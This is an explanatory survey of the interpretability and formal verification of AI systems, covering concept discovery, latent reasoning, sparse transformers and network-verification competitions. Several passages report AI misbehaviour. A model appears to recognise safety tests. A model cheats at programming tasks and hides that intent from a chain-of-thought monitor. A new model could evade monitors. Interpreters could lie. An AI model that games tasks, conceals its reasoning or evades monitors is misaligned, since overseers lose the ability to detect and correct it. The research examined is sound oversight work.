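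To test whether a concept was new, the researchers ran AlphaZero's network on positions from its own games and from grandmasters' games, and extracted the main directions in which the activations varied in each set. They kept a concept only if the directions from AlphaZero's games reconstructed it more closely than the same number of directions from grandmasters' games, whatever that number was. This removed 27.1 per cent of the concepts left after the first stage, so fewer than 20 in 1,000 candidates survived both stages. The test is indirect, because grandmasters may know an idea that they rarely play.

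Four grandmasters, who had all held world championship titles, then tried to solve puzzles based on these concepts. After studying AlphaZero's solutions, they tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
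| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

The grandmasters' combined score rose from 25 to 47 per cent. They improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, did equally well on 3 and got worse on 2. Schut and colleagues report that the average gain was statistically significant, but they call the study a proof of concept. A cruder test counts only whether each score rose or fell. If gains and losses were equally likely, at least 8 of the 10 changes would be gains about one time in 18. The new puzzles may also have been easier, or the grandmasters may have learned to expect strange moves. A group that studied random positions from AlphaZero's games would have helped rule out these explanations, but only the student networks had such a comparison.

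In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move, then retreated it to that square. The pawn move weakened the black king's defences, so White could later give up the queen for two less valuable pieces and still have the better position. Without that weakness, the sacrifice would have lost. A strong player can follow each idea, and provoking a weakness is a familiar one, but the combination surprised the grandmaster.

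This is fairly good evidence that people can learn to use at least some concepts that a machine found first, but weaker evidence that they can fully understand them. Schut and colleagues admit that it isn't clear exactly what the puzzles for this concept have in common as AlphaZero represents them. The grandmasters may therefore have learned to use an idea that nobody can define. That is enough to win games, but a verifier would also want to know when the system will apply the idea. The study also chose concepts that were teachable and taught them to some of the world's best players, so we can learn little from it about how many concepts can't be taught.

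### Yampolskiy's two claims

In *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, Yampolskiy (2019) argues that people can never fully understand some decisions made by advanced AI systems. His first claim, unexplainability, is that such systems could not explain some of their decisions in a way that is both completely accurate and comprehensible. His second, incomprehensibility, is that no person could completely understand any fully accurate explanation of certain decisions. The two definitions are nearly the same, but he supports them with different arguments.

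His example of unexplainability is a network that uses a hundred facts about an applicant to decide on a loan. Listing every fact and its weight would be accurate but useless. Naming only the two most important facts would be easy to understand, but it would be inaccurate because the other 98 also contributed. He adds a counting argument like the one about random tables, but this one also doesn't show that the decisions of trained systems lack short descriptions.

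The loan example doesn't account for decisions that a few facts can determine. If the network rejects everyone who has an unpaid loan, then "you have an unpaid loan" is a short and completely accurate reason for a rejection, whatever the other 99 facts are. Yampolskiy's dilemma applies to decisions that have no such reason.

He also compares decisions to mathematical statements, some of which are true but unprovable, according to Gödel's theorem. However, any decision a computer reaches has a finite record of calculation, which proves that the system makes that decision on that input. Whether the decision is good is a separate question, and there may be no proof that it is.

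To argue that AI can be incomprehensible, Yampolskiy points out that people can hold only about seven items in short-term memory, while a machine can remember billions. But this limits how much a person can think about at once, and people can understand explanations much longer than that. They can group details into larger units. For example, 149217761945 has twelve digits, but a person who sees the years 1492, 1776 and 1945 in it has only three items to remember. People can also write things down and divide up the work. According to Hubinger, Olah thought that a complete explanation of a network might be as long as the code of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and that people could still understand it.

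Mathematicians have already produced explanations that are too long for one person to check. The proof that classifies the finite simple groups, which are the building blocks of a large part of algebra, fills tens of thousands of pages by about a hundred authors. Each author could use the others' theorems without checking every proof. Relying on other people's work in this way is risky. Experts announced in the early 1980s that the proof was complete, but one part had a serious gap that mathematicians didn't close until 2004.

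Dividing an explanation among people works only if each person can understand their part with a short summary of the others. If a network has 1,000 parts and each depends on five others, there are 5,000 dependencies to check. If each depends on all the others, there are 999,000, and nobody can understand one part without knowing the rest. Dividing the work therefore helps much more when an explanation is long than when its parts depend heavily on each other.

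Yampolskiy makes the stronger argument that some concepts may require more intelligence than anyone has. He predicts a barrier at an IQ of 250 or lower. A class of five-year-olds could not understand quantum physics by dividing up the chapters of a textbook, and adults may be in the same position with a far more intelligent system. This may be true, but the evidence for it is an analogy. IQ ranks people against one another and does not measure how hard a concept is. Adults can also build up difficult concepts over generations, as physicists did with quantum mechanics. Yampolskiy grants that people could in theory follow such a system's reasoning given infinite time. His argument therefore better supports the claim that understanding would be impractical than the claim that it is impossible in principle.

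### Whether capable systems share concepts

The natural abstractions hypothesis, which John Wentworth has developed, is that features of the world lead almost any system that learns about it to form the same concepts. If this is right, alien concepts will be less common than Olah's curve implies.

The essay *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* argues that whether an advanced system will use concepts people lack depends on the type of concept. For everyday objects such as dogs, there may be no better way to recognise them than by the features people already use, so a more capable system would have no reason to abandon those features. But it might replace today's theoretical concepts, as physicists have several times replaced those of the ancient Greeks. It might also invent concepts for a special purpose, as people invented the concept of a pawn for chess. This division seems sensible, and AlphaZero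 fits it reasonably well, since it shares many human concepts but combines them in ways that are new to people.

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that the representations in AI models are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They found that vision models and language models measure the distance between items more similarly as the models get larger. One way to test this is to give photographs to a vision model and their captions to a language model, then compare which items each model places close together. If the vision model's two nearest neighbours for "dog" are "wolf" and "fox", and the language model's are "wolf" and "cat", the overlap is one half.

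Larger models can score higher on such tests by luck, because researchers often report the best match between any layer of one model and any layer of the other. Two models with 12 layers each have 144 pairs of layers, but two with 48 layers each have 2,304, which gives more chances for a high score. Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, corrected for this by shuffling the items to measure how similar two models look by chance. According to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), this removed most of the growth in global similarity. Larger models still matched more closely in which items are neighbours, but not in how far apart those neighbours are. Similarly, two maps could show the same villages around each town but place them at different distances.

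Researchers still disagree about what this means. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) argues that applying the correction to the best match across layers can itself remove the global trend, so global convergence remains an open question. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, even between models and the human brain, but finds no consensus on what they are converging towards. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) warns that some of the apparent agreement between representations may be spurious correlation.

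The agreement about neighbours is encouraging for interpretability but does not settle whether models will have concepts that people lack. Photographs and captions mostly depict or describe things people already have words for. Models trained on human text and images may also agree because they learned from similar data. Even if all capable systems converged on the same concepts, people might not share them. For example, if the most accurate physics requires ideas that nobody has had, convergence would lead every advanced system to those ideas.

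### Concepts that a model can put into words

Anthropic's July 2026 paper *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* uses a new tool, the Jacobian lens, to study which concepts a model is ready to express. For each token in the vocabulary, the lens finds the direction in a layer's activations that most directly makes the model more likely, on average over a thousand prompts, to produce that token at that point or later. Researchers can then compare the activations with all these directions to list the words the model is disposed to use, including words that appear neither in its output nor in any reasoning it writes out.

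In one experiment, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport, and the lens showed "Soccer" just before the model gave that answer. When they replaced the "Soccer" direction with the "Rugby" direction, the model answered "Rugby".

They then split the model's representation of each concept into a part that a few of these directions can express and a remainder. The expressible part typically contained only 6 to 7 per cent of the variance. But when they swapped one concept for another using only this part, the new concept reached the model's top five answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent when they swapped only the remainder at the same strength. Across all the model's activations, the expressible part accounted for at most 10 per cent of the variance in every layer.

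These figures measure variance, which is the size of a signal, so they do not show that 90 per cent of the model's computation is inexpressible. The swaps show that a small signal can have important effects. When the expressible part was suppressed, the model could still write fluently and interpret its input, but it struggled with more complex reasoning. A lot of routine processing therefore seems to happen outside this part, but nobody has measured what share of the computation that is.

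Some concepts that the lens doesn't show are familiar to people. When the researchers asked the model to continue a passage about past events, it used the right tense, but the word "past" never appeared in the lens. The word did appear when they asked the model when the events took place. In the first case, the model had used an ordinary grammatical concept without preparing to talk about it.

The lens could help an inspector. During some safety tests it showed words such as "fake" and "fictional", which suggests that the model had recognised the test, and removing those representations sometimes revealed malicious tendencies. But the basic lens finds only concepts that match a single token. The researchers describe extensions to longer words and phrases, but the lens is not designed to identify a concept that has no name. At best, such a concept might appear as an odd mixture of familiar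 words.

### AI systems as interpreters

Hubinger suspects that interpretability falls at the end of Olah's curve only because the curve assumes a human interpreter. He thinks interpretability might keep rising or level off if AI systems helped. An AI interpreter could examine far more features than a research team could, and could choose examples to suit a particular learner. *Unsupervised methods for concept discovery in AlphaZero* connects the chess study to Collin Burns's argument that methods for finding concepts without human labels should keep working on superhuman systems. These methods can find a direction in the activations, but someone still has to work out what it means.

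Translation is easiest when people already have the concept and the network just stores it in an unfamiliar form. When they lack it, an interpreter may still be able to describe its consequences. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* uses the example of a modern physicist who arrives in the year 500 with electronic equipment and struggles to explain how it works. The physicist could still tell people which wire not to touch. Similarly, a verifier who cannot follow a system's plan may only need to know whether the plan will disable an alarm.

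Someone who relies on an interpreter to explain an AI system's concepts has to trust that interpreter. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* calls this an extra point of failure, because a system that explains itself could lie. Yampolskiy warns that an advanced AI could tailor believable lies to the limits of particular people. An honest interpreter could also fail if the system it studies suddenly develops new concepts.

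Training does not easily solve this problem. Suppose developers reward an interpreter whenever people judge its answers to be correct. It might learn to report what the system represents or to predict what people will believe. The two strategies earn the same reward whenever people judge correctly. They give different answers when, for example, someone has tampered with the alarm in a way no person would notice. Developers cannot tell which strategy the interpreter has learned by adding more training examples that people can judge.

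Using several models as interpreters helps if they make different mistakes, but models that converge on similar representations may miss the same things. A weaker, better understood interpreter would be easier to trust but might lack the concepts needed for the translation.

People need to trust an interpreter much less when they can check its answer. If it reports that a certain input makes the system disable the alarm, the verifier can test this by running the system on that input in a simulation. But if the interpreter reports that no such input exists, the verifier needs either a proof or a good reason to believe it.

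## How architecture and training make a system harder or easier to understand

A verifier needs less help interpreting a system when it reasons in words she can read. Whether it does depends partly on what developers decide before and during training. Letting a model reason in its activations instead of in words, for example, makes it harder to understand. Other decisions make a model easier to understand but often require more computing power.

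### Reasoning in words and in vectors

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps of computation it can do in sequence before it produces a token. Developers get around this limit by training the model to write down intermediate results and read them back, in text called a *chain of thought*. They can also feed a layer's activations straight back into the model without turning them into words, which researchers call *latent reasoning*, or sometimes "neuralese".

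Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) give an example in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* Carmen takes 10 minutes to finish a crossword and 5 to finish a sudoku, and she solves 3 crosswords and 8 sudokus. To find her total time, a model has to work out the time for each kind of puzzle and then add the two. A model that reasons in text might write "10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40, 30 + 40 = 70", and a reader can check each step.

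Coconut, a latent reasoning design, instead feeds six vectors back into the model and then answers 70. An observer sees only that each vector contains hundreds of numbers. To interpret the vectors, Dilgren and Wiegreffe listed the ten tokens the model would be most likely to produce from each one if it had to produce a token at that point. The table shows the numbers among those tokens that matter for this problem.

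| Position | Numbers among the favoured tokens |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3, 10 |
| 2 | 30 |
| 4 | 5, 8 |
| 5 | 40 |
| 6 | 30 |
| 7 (after the last vector) | 70 |

Across four small models, Dilgren and Wiegreffe found the expected solution, complete and valid, in the decoded numbers for 65 to 93 per cent of the arithmetic problems that the models answered correctly. They let numbers in the question fill gaps in the decoded steps. When they searched for solutions to unrelated problems, they found one only 2 to 8 per cent of the time, so the method does not simply find whatever researchers look for.

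Dilgren and Wiegreffe also changed a number in the question and checked whether the decoded result changed to match. For 67 per cent of the smaller Coconut model's correct answers, they could find a solution in which every step passed three such tests. The rate was much lower for the larger Coconut model. The developers of these designs had trained the models on written solutions, and Dilgren and Wiegreffe warn that a model that learned latent reasoning without such training might be harder to decode.

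Even a vector that clearly decodes to "30" may play no part in the answer. Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, trained a comparison model that had extra positions for computation but did not feed vectors back. Intermediate results appeared in it too, overall more often than in one of the latent reasoning models. Removing Coconut's vectors cut its accuracy from 35.7 to 7.7 per cent on arithmetic, but only from 98.0 to 97.8 per cent on a logic task. Someone who decoded the vectors on the logic task might have found a convincing account of reasoning that the model did not need.

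Developers can also design latent steps that are easier to decode. *Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?* (2026) describes a model that reasons in a fixed set of codes, which a decoder turns back into text. The decoder gets the mathematics right but sometimes gets other details wrong, such as writing "Ethan" for "Eliza" or "miles" for "meters". The paper calls these errors inconsequential, which is fair for arithmetic, but they would matter to a monitor that had to identify whose bank account an AI system was about to use.

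### How much a model can do between words

All of these experiments used models with about a billion parameters or fewer. The question became pressing for a much larger model in September 2026, when *The Information* reported that OpenAI had used a technique called recurrent depth in its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra. A model with recurrent depth runs a block of its layers several times for each token, and each pass starts from the output of the one before (Kahn, 2026, *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future ...*). For example, if a four-layer model runs layers 2 and 3 three times, each token goes through eight layers of processing (Astral Codex Ten, *The Specter Of Neuralese*).

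A model's depth is the number of layers a token goes through, counting repeats. Suppose a plan needs 1,000 layers of processing in sequence. A model with a depth of 100 needs ten passes, so it must write at least nine tokens along the way. A model with a depth of 200 needs only five passes and four tokens, which gives an observer less to read.

*What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, did not deny that Astra uses recurrence, but said that Astra's depth is "within a factor of two of GPT-4", a 2023 model. If so, Astra still has to write down much of its reasoning on hard problems. Astral Codex Ten adds that an ordinary transformer with twice as many layers would raise the same concern. However, loops make extra depth easier to add, and several experts Kahn interviewed were less worried about Astra than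 about other companies taking the technique further.

### When the written reasoning does not match

*Chain-of-thought monitorability* is how well someone can detect a model's misbehaviour by reading its chain of thought. In July 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute and other organisations published a joint statement, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues), which gives two reasons why such monitoring can work. A transformer needs the text as working memory on hard tasks, and it often writes out its reasoning even on easier tasks where it may not need to.

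Neither reason guarantees a complete record. A model that can solve Carmen's problem in one pass might write only "70", or describe a method it didn't use. On hard tasks, the model has to do some of its reasoning in the text, but the part that would worry an inspector might stay in the activations. Korbak and colleagues therefore say that a harmless-looking chain of thought is not strong evidence of safety when the model could have done the task without writing out its reasoning.

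They also describe how training can weaken the match between the text and the computation:

- If developers reward only correct results, nothing in the reward keeps the reasoning in ordinary English. Language models in earlier research drifted away from English under this kind of training.
- If developers reward the reasoning itself, for example for being short or inoffensive, the model may learn to write text that scores well but reflects its decisions less faithfully.
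- If developers reward answers for looking good, the effect can spread to the reasoning, because the same weights produce both.

Baker, Huizinga and colleagues tested a monitor on a model that sometimes cheated at programming tasks (*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*). A monitor that read the model's chain of thought could catch far more cheating than one that saw only its actions and outputs, even when the monitor was a weaker model. But when the researchers also penalised the model for reasoning about cheating, it learned to leave its intentions out of the chain of thought and still cheated at a substantial rate.

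For this reason, OpenAI's practice has been to hide the chain of thought from the automated graders that set rewards in training. When it announced its first reasoning model in 2024, it said that it would not train the chain of thought to follow company policy or please users. Hiding the chain of thought from the graders removes the direct pressure on it, but indirect pressure remains because the graders still reward answers. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) similarly recommends against using its own scores as a training goal. The scores measure whether a reader can follow the chain of thought and whether it covers the reasoning behind the answer, and a model could learn to raise them without becoming easier to monitor.

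### The fall in GPT-6 Astra

Tests early in 2026 found that models had little control over how they wrote their reasoning, which was encouraging because a model that cannot shape its reasoning when asked is unlikely to disguise it well. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* describes how researchers told models to change the way they wrote their reasoning, for example by answering a genetics question without using the word "chromosome". OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Thinking succeeded 0.3 per cent of the time when its chains of thought were 10,000 characters long. The accompanying study covered more than 13 models, most of which succeeded less than 10 per cent of the time. Reinforcement learning, which rewards results, reduced the models' control by more than a factor of ten.

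Six months later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published when Astra was released, said that Astra was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra can control its chain of thought better and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes the system card as saying that the decline appeared in OpenAI's standard evaluations. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the card as calling it a "substantial decrease", with significantly lower scores at most output lengths, so shorter answers are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

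OpenAI also concluded that models like Astra could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions, though it stresses that this finding comes largely from tests in which researchers told the model to evade them. It found no evidence that Astra hides encoded reasoning in ordinary-looking text, which suggests that the risk of evasion may be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor did. This is reassuring if the flags are reliable, but a model may also receive fewer flags because it reveals less.

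The published results do not show how much of the fall, if any, comes from recurrent depth. Kahn quotes Pachocki as saying that monitoring could become harder for reasons other than changes in architecture. To separate the causes, someone would have to train two models that are identical except that one has loops, and compare their monitorability.

### Explanations that go out of date

An explanation of a model can be correct when someone writes it and wrong a week later if the model uses *continual learning*, in which its weights keep changing while people use it. Suppose the staircase network learned in this way, and an update changed the offset in h3 from −2 to −3. Unit h3 would then be 0 for every input, so the light would no longer turn on when both switches were up and the maintenance signal was on. The inspector's explanation was completely faithful before the update and included this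 exception, so it would now be wrong about one input in eight. The opposite change would add the exception to a network that had none. Tests with the maintenance signal off would detect neither change.

An update to a large network may change many features slightly, and it may be hard to tell which earlier conclusions about the network still hold. If a team needs a month to check a model and the weights change every day, the team's report will always describe an old version. Developers can avoid this by freezing the weights and releasing updates in batches, but the model then learns more slowly.

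A system that keeps notes from one use to the next can also change its behaviour without changing its weights. Real explanations of a model are partial, and the notes may take the model outside the conditions under which researchers checked those explanations. A completely faithful explanation would cover the effects of the notes, because they are part of the model's input. Two copies of one model with different notes may also behave differently, so an audit of one may not apply to the other.

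Developers are building agents that work over long periods. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra* announces a new way for its coding agent, Codex, to preserve and retrieve information during sessions too long for the model to take in at once. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) now has an appendix on "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. An inspector can at least read an agent's notes if they are in plain text, but if they are stored as vectors, she has to decode them first, as with latent reasoning.

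### Transformers with few connections

Developers can also design a model to make its internal parts easier to understand. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained small transformers on Python code. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each part of the network and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. A neuron with so few connections can't easily take part in many unrelated computations, which should reduce superposition.

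To test this, they wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to end a piece of text. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well when they froze everything else at its average activation. The circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in ordinary, or dense, models with the same overall performance. Removing only the circuit badly damaged performance on its task.

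The circuit for quotation marks has 12 parts and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another has a positive value for a double mark and a negative value for a single one. An attention layer then copies the second neuron's value to the end of the text, where the model uses it.

Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It has 7 parts and 4 connections, and it works by averaging the number of opening brackets over all the tokens so far. Gao and colleagues realised that a long list would dilute this average. Two opening brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but two among 100 give only 0.02. They predicted that the model would close long nested lists with too few brackets, and it did. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake. This is good evidence for the explanation, because the researchers used it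 to predict failures on inputs they had not used to find it.

The explanations are still limited to particular tasks. The main components of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, of which the task uses 9. Those of the bracket circuit have 283 connections, and nobody has explained what most of them do. Each of the three circuits that the team studied by hand took a researcher about a day to interpret.

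*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) takes a step towards explanations that do not depend on a chosen task. It finds that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in such models can be explained individually, far more than in a dense model. Barez and colleagues list other designs meant to be readable, including Kolmogorov–Arnold networks. These learn a curve for each connection instead of a single weight, so a person can plot what each connection does. A network can still be hard to understand even when every connection is readable, as in the small example of the staircase light, which has only fifteen simple numbers.

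The main drawback of weight-sparse models is that, by Gao and colleagues' estimate, training and running one takes 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as a dense model of similar ability. The researchers also had trouble keeping the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They think weight-sparse models will probably never match the most capable dense ones, and suggest using them to study patterns that may also occur in dense models. In another experiment, they trained sparse models alongside a dense one, with a translator between their activations. Changing the "type of quotation mark" feature in a sparse model then changed the dense model's choice of mark, but these results are preliminary.

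### Rudin's argument

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that people often accept opaque models without gaining any accuracy. In a 2019 paper, *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead*, she rejects the common belief that a more accurate model has to be harder to understand. She also objects to explaining an opaque model with a second, simpler one. If the simpler model always agreed with the original, nobody would need the original, and if it sometimes disagrees, people can't rely on it as an explanation.

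Her best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial system that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. It can take more than a hundred facts into account, and its formula is secret. Rudin and her colleagues found a list of three rules that is about as accurate on data from Florida. It predicts an arrest within two years if the person is:

- a man aged 18 to 20
- aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences
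- anyone with more than three prior offences

Anyone can see what this list does, and can object to it, for instance because it uses sex and age.

Rudin also gives a general reason to expect such models. On many problems, a large number of different models are almost equally accurate, and in a large and varied collection at least one is likely to be simple. Limited data adds to the number of good candidates. For example, if a model is right about 65 per cent of the time on 1,000 test cases, chance alone typically moves that figure by about 1.5 percentage points, so these cases cannot distinguish models whose accuracy differs by less than that. This argument does not prove that every problem has an accurate simple model, and finding one can take a lot of computation.

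The evidence that readable models can be as accurate as opaque ones is strongest for tables of meaningful facts, such as a person's age and criminal record. It is weaker for images and sound, where the raw data consist of thousands of numbers that mean little individually. Rudin's group has built image classifiers that explain a decision by showing similar parts of training images, such as the beak of a particular kind of bird, and their accuracy is close to that of ordinary networks. They still use an ordinary deep network to measure similarity, so part of the decision remains opaque. Nobody has built a fully readable model that can write and reason as well as today's large language models, and Rudin's examples give little reason to expect one soon.

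### The price of staying readable

The accuracy or computation a developer must sacrifice for a readable system varies widely. For predictions from tables, the sacrifice may be close to zero. For reasoning in text, Dilgren and Wiegreffe's results suggest that it is modest, at least in small models. On arithmetic, their larger text-reasoning model was right 59 per cent of the time and used about 30 tokens per problem, while the better of the two latent reasoning designs was right 56 per cent of the time and used about 13. Kahn reports that, in some studies, looped transformers matched ordinary ones with 50 to 90 per cent less computation, so a developer that avoids loops might need two to ten times as much. Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much. At that ratio, a readable equivalent of a $100 million training run would cost $10 billion to $100 billion.

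It is less clear whether making a system understandable requires giving up more as the system becomes more capable. Wolfram's claim that understandability requires giving up much of the power of computation implies that it does. When Gao and colleagues made a model larger but kept the same number of nonzero weights, it became both more capable and easier to interpret, which is some evidence against a fixed trade-off. They have not shown that this continues in much larger models, and they concede that complex abilities may have no simple description.

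The more a model can work out between words, the less it gains from writing its reasoning out, so developers probably have to give up more to keep that reasoning readable. The developer bears this loss, while much of the benefit of being able to monitor the model goes to other people. A company that keeps its own models readable also can't stop competitors from building less readable ones. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher whom Kahn quotes, has therefore asked for a common industry standard on monitorability.

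## What can be proved about a system without understanding it

Even if developers do not keep a system readable, a verifier may be able to prove something about it. A computer can check a proof that nobody understands.

### A proof that nobody can read

A Pythagorean triple is a set of whole numbers a, b and c, such as 3, 4 and 5, for which a² + b² = c². For decades, mathematicians wondered whether it was possible to colour every whole number red or blue so that no triple was all one colour. *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer* (Heule, Kullmann and Marek, 2016) proved that this is possible for the numbers from 1 to 7,824 but not for those from 1 to 7,825.

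A computer can check a successful colouring of the first 7,824 numbers in a second. Showing that every colouring fails at 7,825 is much harder, because the number of colourings has 2,356 digits. Heule and colleagues wrote two conditions for each Pythagorean triple, one requiring at least one red number and the other at least one blue number. Their software split the problem into a million parts, then into billions of smaller ones, and 800 processor cores worked through them in about two days.

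The software also recorded a proof. Most of its lines add a new condition to the list, and the last line is a contradiction. To check a typical line, a computer assumes that the new condition is false and follows the consequences. For example, the list might contain "A or B" and "A or not B", and the new line might be "A". If A were false, B would have to be both true and false, so A must be true. (Some lines add a condition that doesn't follow from the list. The computer then checks that the addition cannot make a solvable list unsolvable.)

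The whole proof takes up almost 200 terabytes. Someone reading a million characters a day would need more than 500,000 years to read it. Heule and colleagues write that, to a human, proofs like this are "a giant heap of random information". People understand what the theorem states and why the checking rules are reliable, but the proof doesn't help them understand why no valid colouring exists once the numbers reach 7,825.

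Chess endgame tables also let people check a result without understanding it, but a computer has to list every position to build one. Nobody had to list every colouring, because one contradiction can rule out an enormous number of them at once.

### Proving a property of a network

Formal verification of a neural network works in a similar way. The staircase light can illustrate the steps:

1. State the property. Here it is that the light's value always stays between 0 and 1.
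2. Choose the region of inputs. The maintenance signal is off, and each switch can be anywhere from 0 to 1, including stuck partway.
3. Calculate bounds for each unit. A + B is between 0 and 2, so h1 is between 0 and 2, h2 is between 0 and 1, and h3 is 0. The light is h1 − 2 × h2 + h3, so it must be between −2 and 2. This is too wide to prove the property.
4. Split the region into cases. If A + B is at most 1, then h2 is 0 and the light is A + B, which is between 0 and 1. If A + B is at least 1, the light is 2 − (A + B), which is also between 0 and 1.

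The property therefore holds for infinitely many inputs, and the proof does not depend on knowing what the network is for.

The bounds in step 3 were too wide because they treated h1 and h2 as unrelated. The same thing happens with relu(x) − relu(x), where relu(x) means max(0, x). The difference is always 0, but if x is between 0 and 1, so is each term, and bounding the terms separately gives a range from −1 to 1.

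Keeping track of formulas removes some of this slack. For x between 0 and 1, relu(x) is x, so the difference is x − x, which is 0. If x ranges from −1 to 1, relu(x) follows one formula below 0 and another above it. Many verification programs then bound relu(x) between two straight lines, such as x/2 and x/2 + 1/2, which narrows the range for the difference to between −1/2 and 1/2. Splitting the region at x = 0 gives exactly 0.

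A unit is undecided if some inputs in the region switch it on and others switch it off. Each undecided unit can double the number of cases, so 50 of them can produce 2^50 cases, or about 10^15. At a million cases a second, a computer would need about 36 years to settle them all. Good programs usually avoid most of this work because they stop splitting a case as soon as its bounds are tight enough.

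### How hard the problem is

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether any input in a given region leads to an output in another given region, even for networks that use only relu units. Their proof starts with a list of conditions, each of which requires at least one of three statements to be true. With q1, q2 and q3 equal to 1 for true and 0 for false, a single relu unit can test a condition:

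y = 1 − max(0, 1 − q1 − q2 − q3)

Each condition adds 1 to the network's output if it holds and 0 if it does not. With 200 conditions, the output reaches 200 only for an input that meets all of them, so proving that it never reaches 200 means proving that no input can meet them all.

Like the results on circuits, this one concerns the worst case. Katz and colleagues also built a verification program and used it on 45 networks from an early collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each had 300 units, whereas earlier specialised programs had handled networks with only 10 to 20 hidden units. They proved, for example, that a network never reports that the way is clear when another aircraft is close enough and on a collision course.

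### What programs could prove in 2026

Researchers have compared verification programs in a yearly competition since 2020. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report the latest results, which cover 13 programs. The original checks of the aircraft networks took between seconds and days, and some never finished. In 2026, three programs settled all 186 questions about these networks, each within a limit of about two minutes.

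The winning program, α,β-CROWN, settled about 94 per cent of the 3,373 questions in the main part of the competition. The table shows some of its results.

| Network | Parameters | Property | Proved | Disproved | Not settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | Same class for reworded sentences | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | Suitable advice in a range of situations | 139 | 47 | 0 |
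| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Same label after slight changes to an image | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.8 million | Same label after slight changes to an image | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Photograph classifiers (CIFAR-100) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | Same label after slight changes to an image | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| VGG16, a large photograph classifier | 138 million | Same label after changes to between one pixel and all of them | 18 | 0 | 0 |

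The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The program proved everything asked about a network with 138 million parameters, but left many questions about transformers with fewer than 80,000 unanswered. Transformers use more complicated operations than ReLU, which makes their outputs harder to bound. The people who set the transformer questions had also removed the easy ones, so the two rows don't compare the designs fairly. These transformers had only two or three layers, and the competition included nothing close to a modern language model.

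Most of the image properties are also narrow. For the transformers, a slight change means altering each colour value by at most 1/255 of its full range. A proof for one photograph does not apply to the next. Some of the aircraft properties are much broader. One is that a network never advises a sharp turn when two aircraft are far apart vertically, whatever their speeds and directions within the system's range.

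Training a network to have tight bounds makes proofs easier but tends to reduce the network's accuracy. One network trained this way labelled 84 per cent of test photographs correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove that the label stayed correct under slight changes for 66 per cent. For a network trained to withstand changes four times as large, the figures were 57 and 35 per cent.

A proof about a network may also fail to hold when the network runs on a computer. Ladner and colleagues point out that many verification methods assume exact arithmetic, whereas computers round their results. If an output is extremely close to a limit, rounding can push it past that limit, even though the proof is correct.

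### Writing down what to prove

A computer can prove a property only if someone first states it exactly. This is easy for images. If x is a photograph and ε is the largest allowed change to a pixel, the property is that every image whose pixels all differ from those of x by at most ε gets the same label as x. But this leaves out a lot, since a network that gave every image the same label would satisfy it.

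There is no agreed formal statement of "this system does not deceive people". We could require that the system never outputs a false sentence, but this would rule out fiction and honest mistakes while still permitting true sentences chosen to mislead. Requiring that the system never asserts something it represents as false seems closer to what people mean. But to check this, a verifier would have to know what the system represents, and the proof was meant for cases where nobody can find that out.

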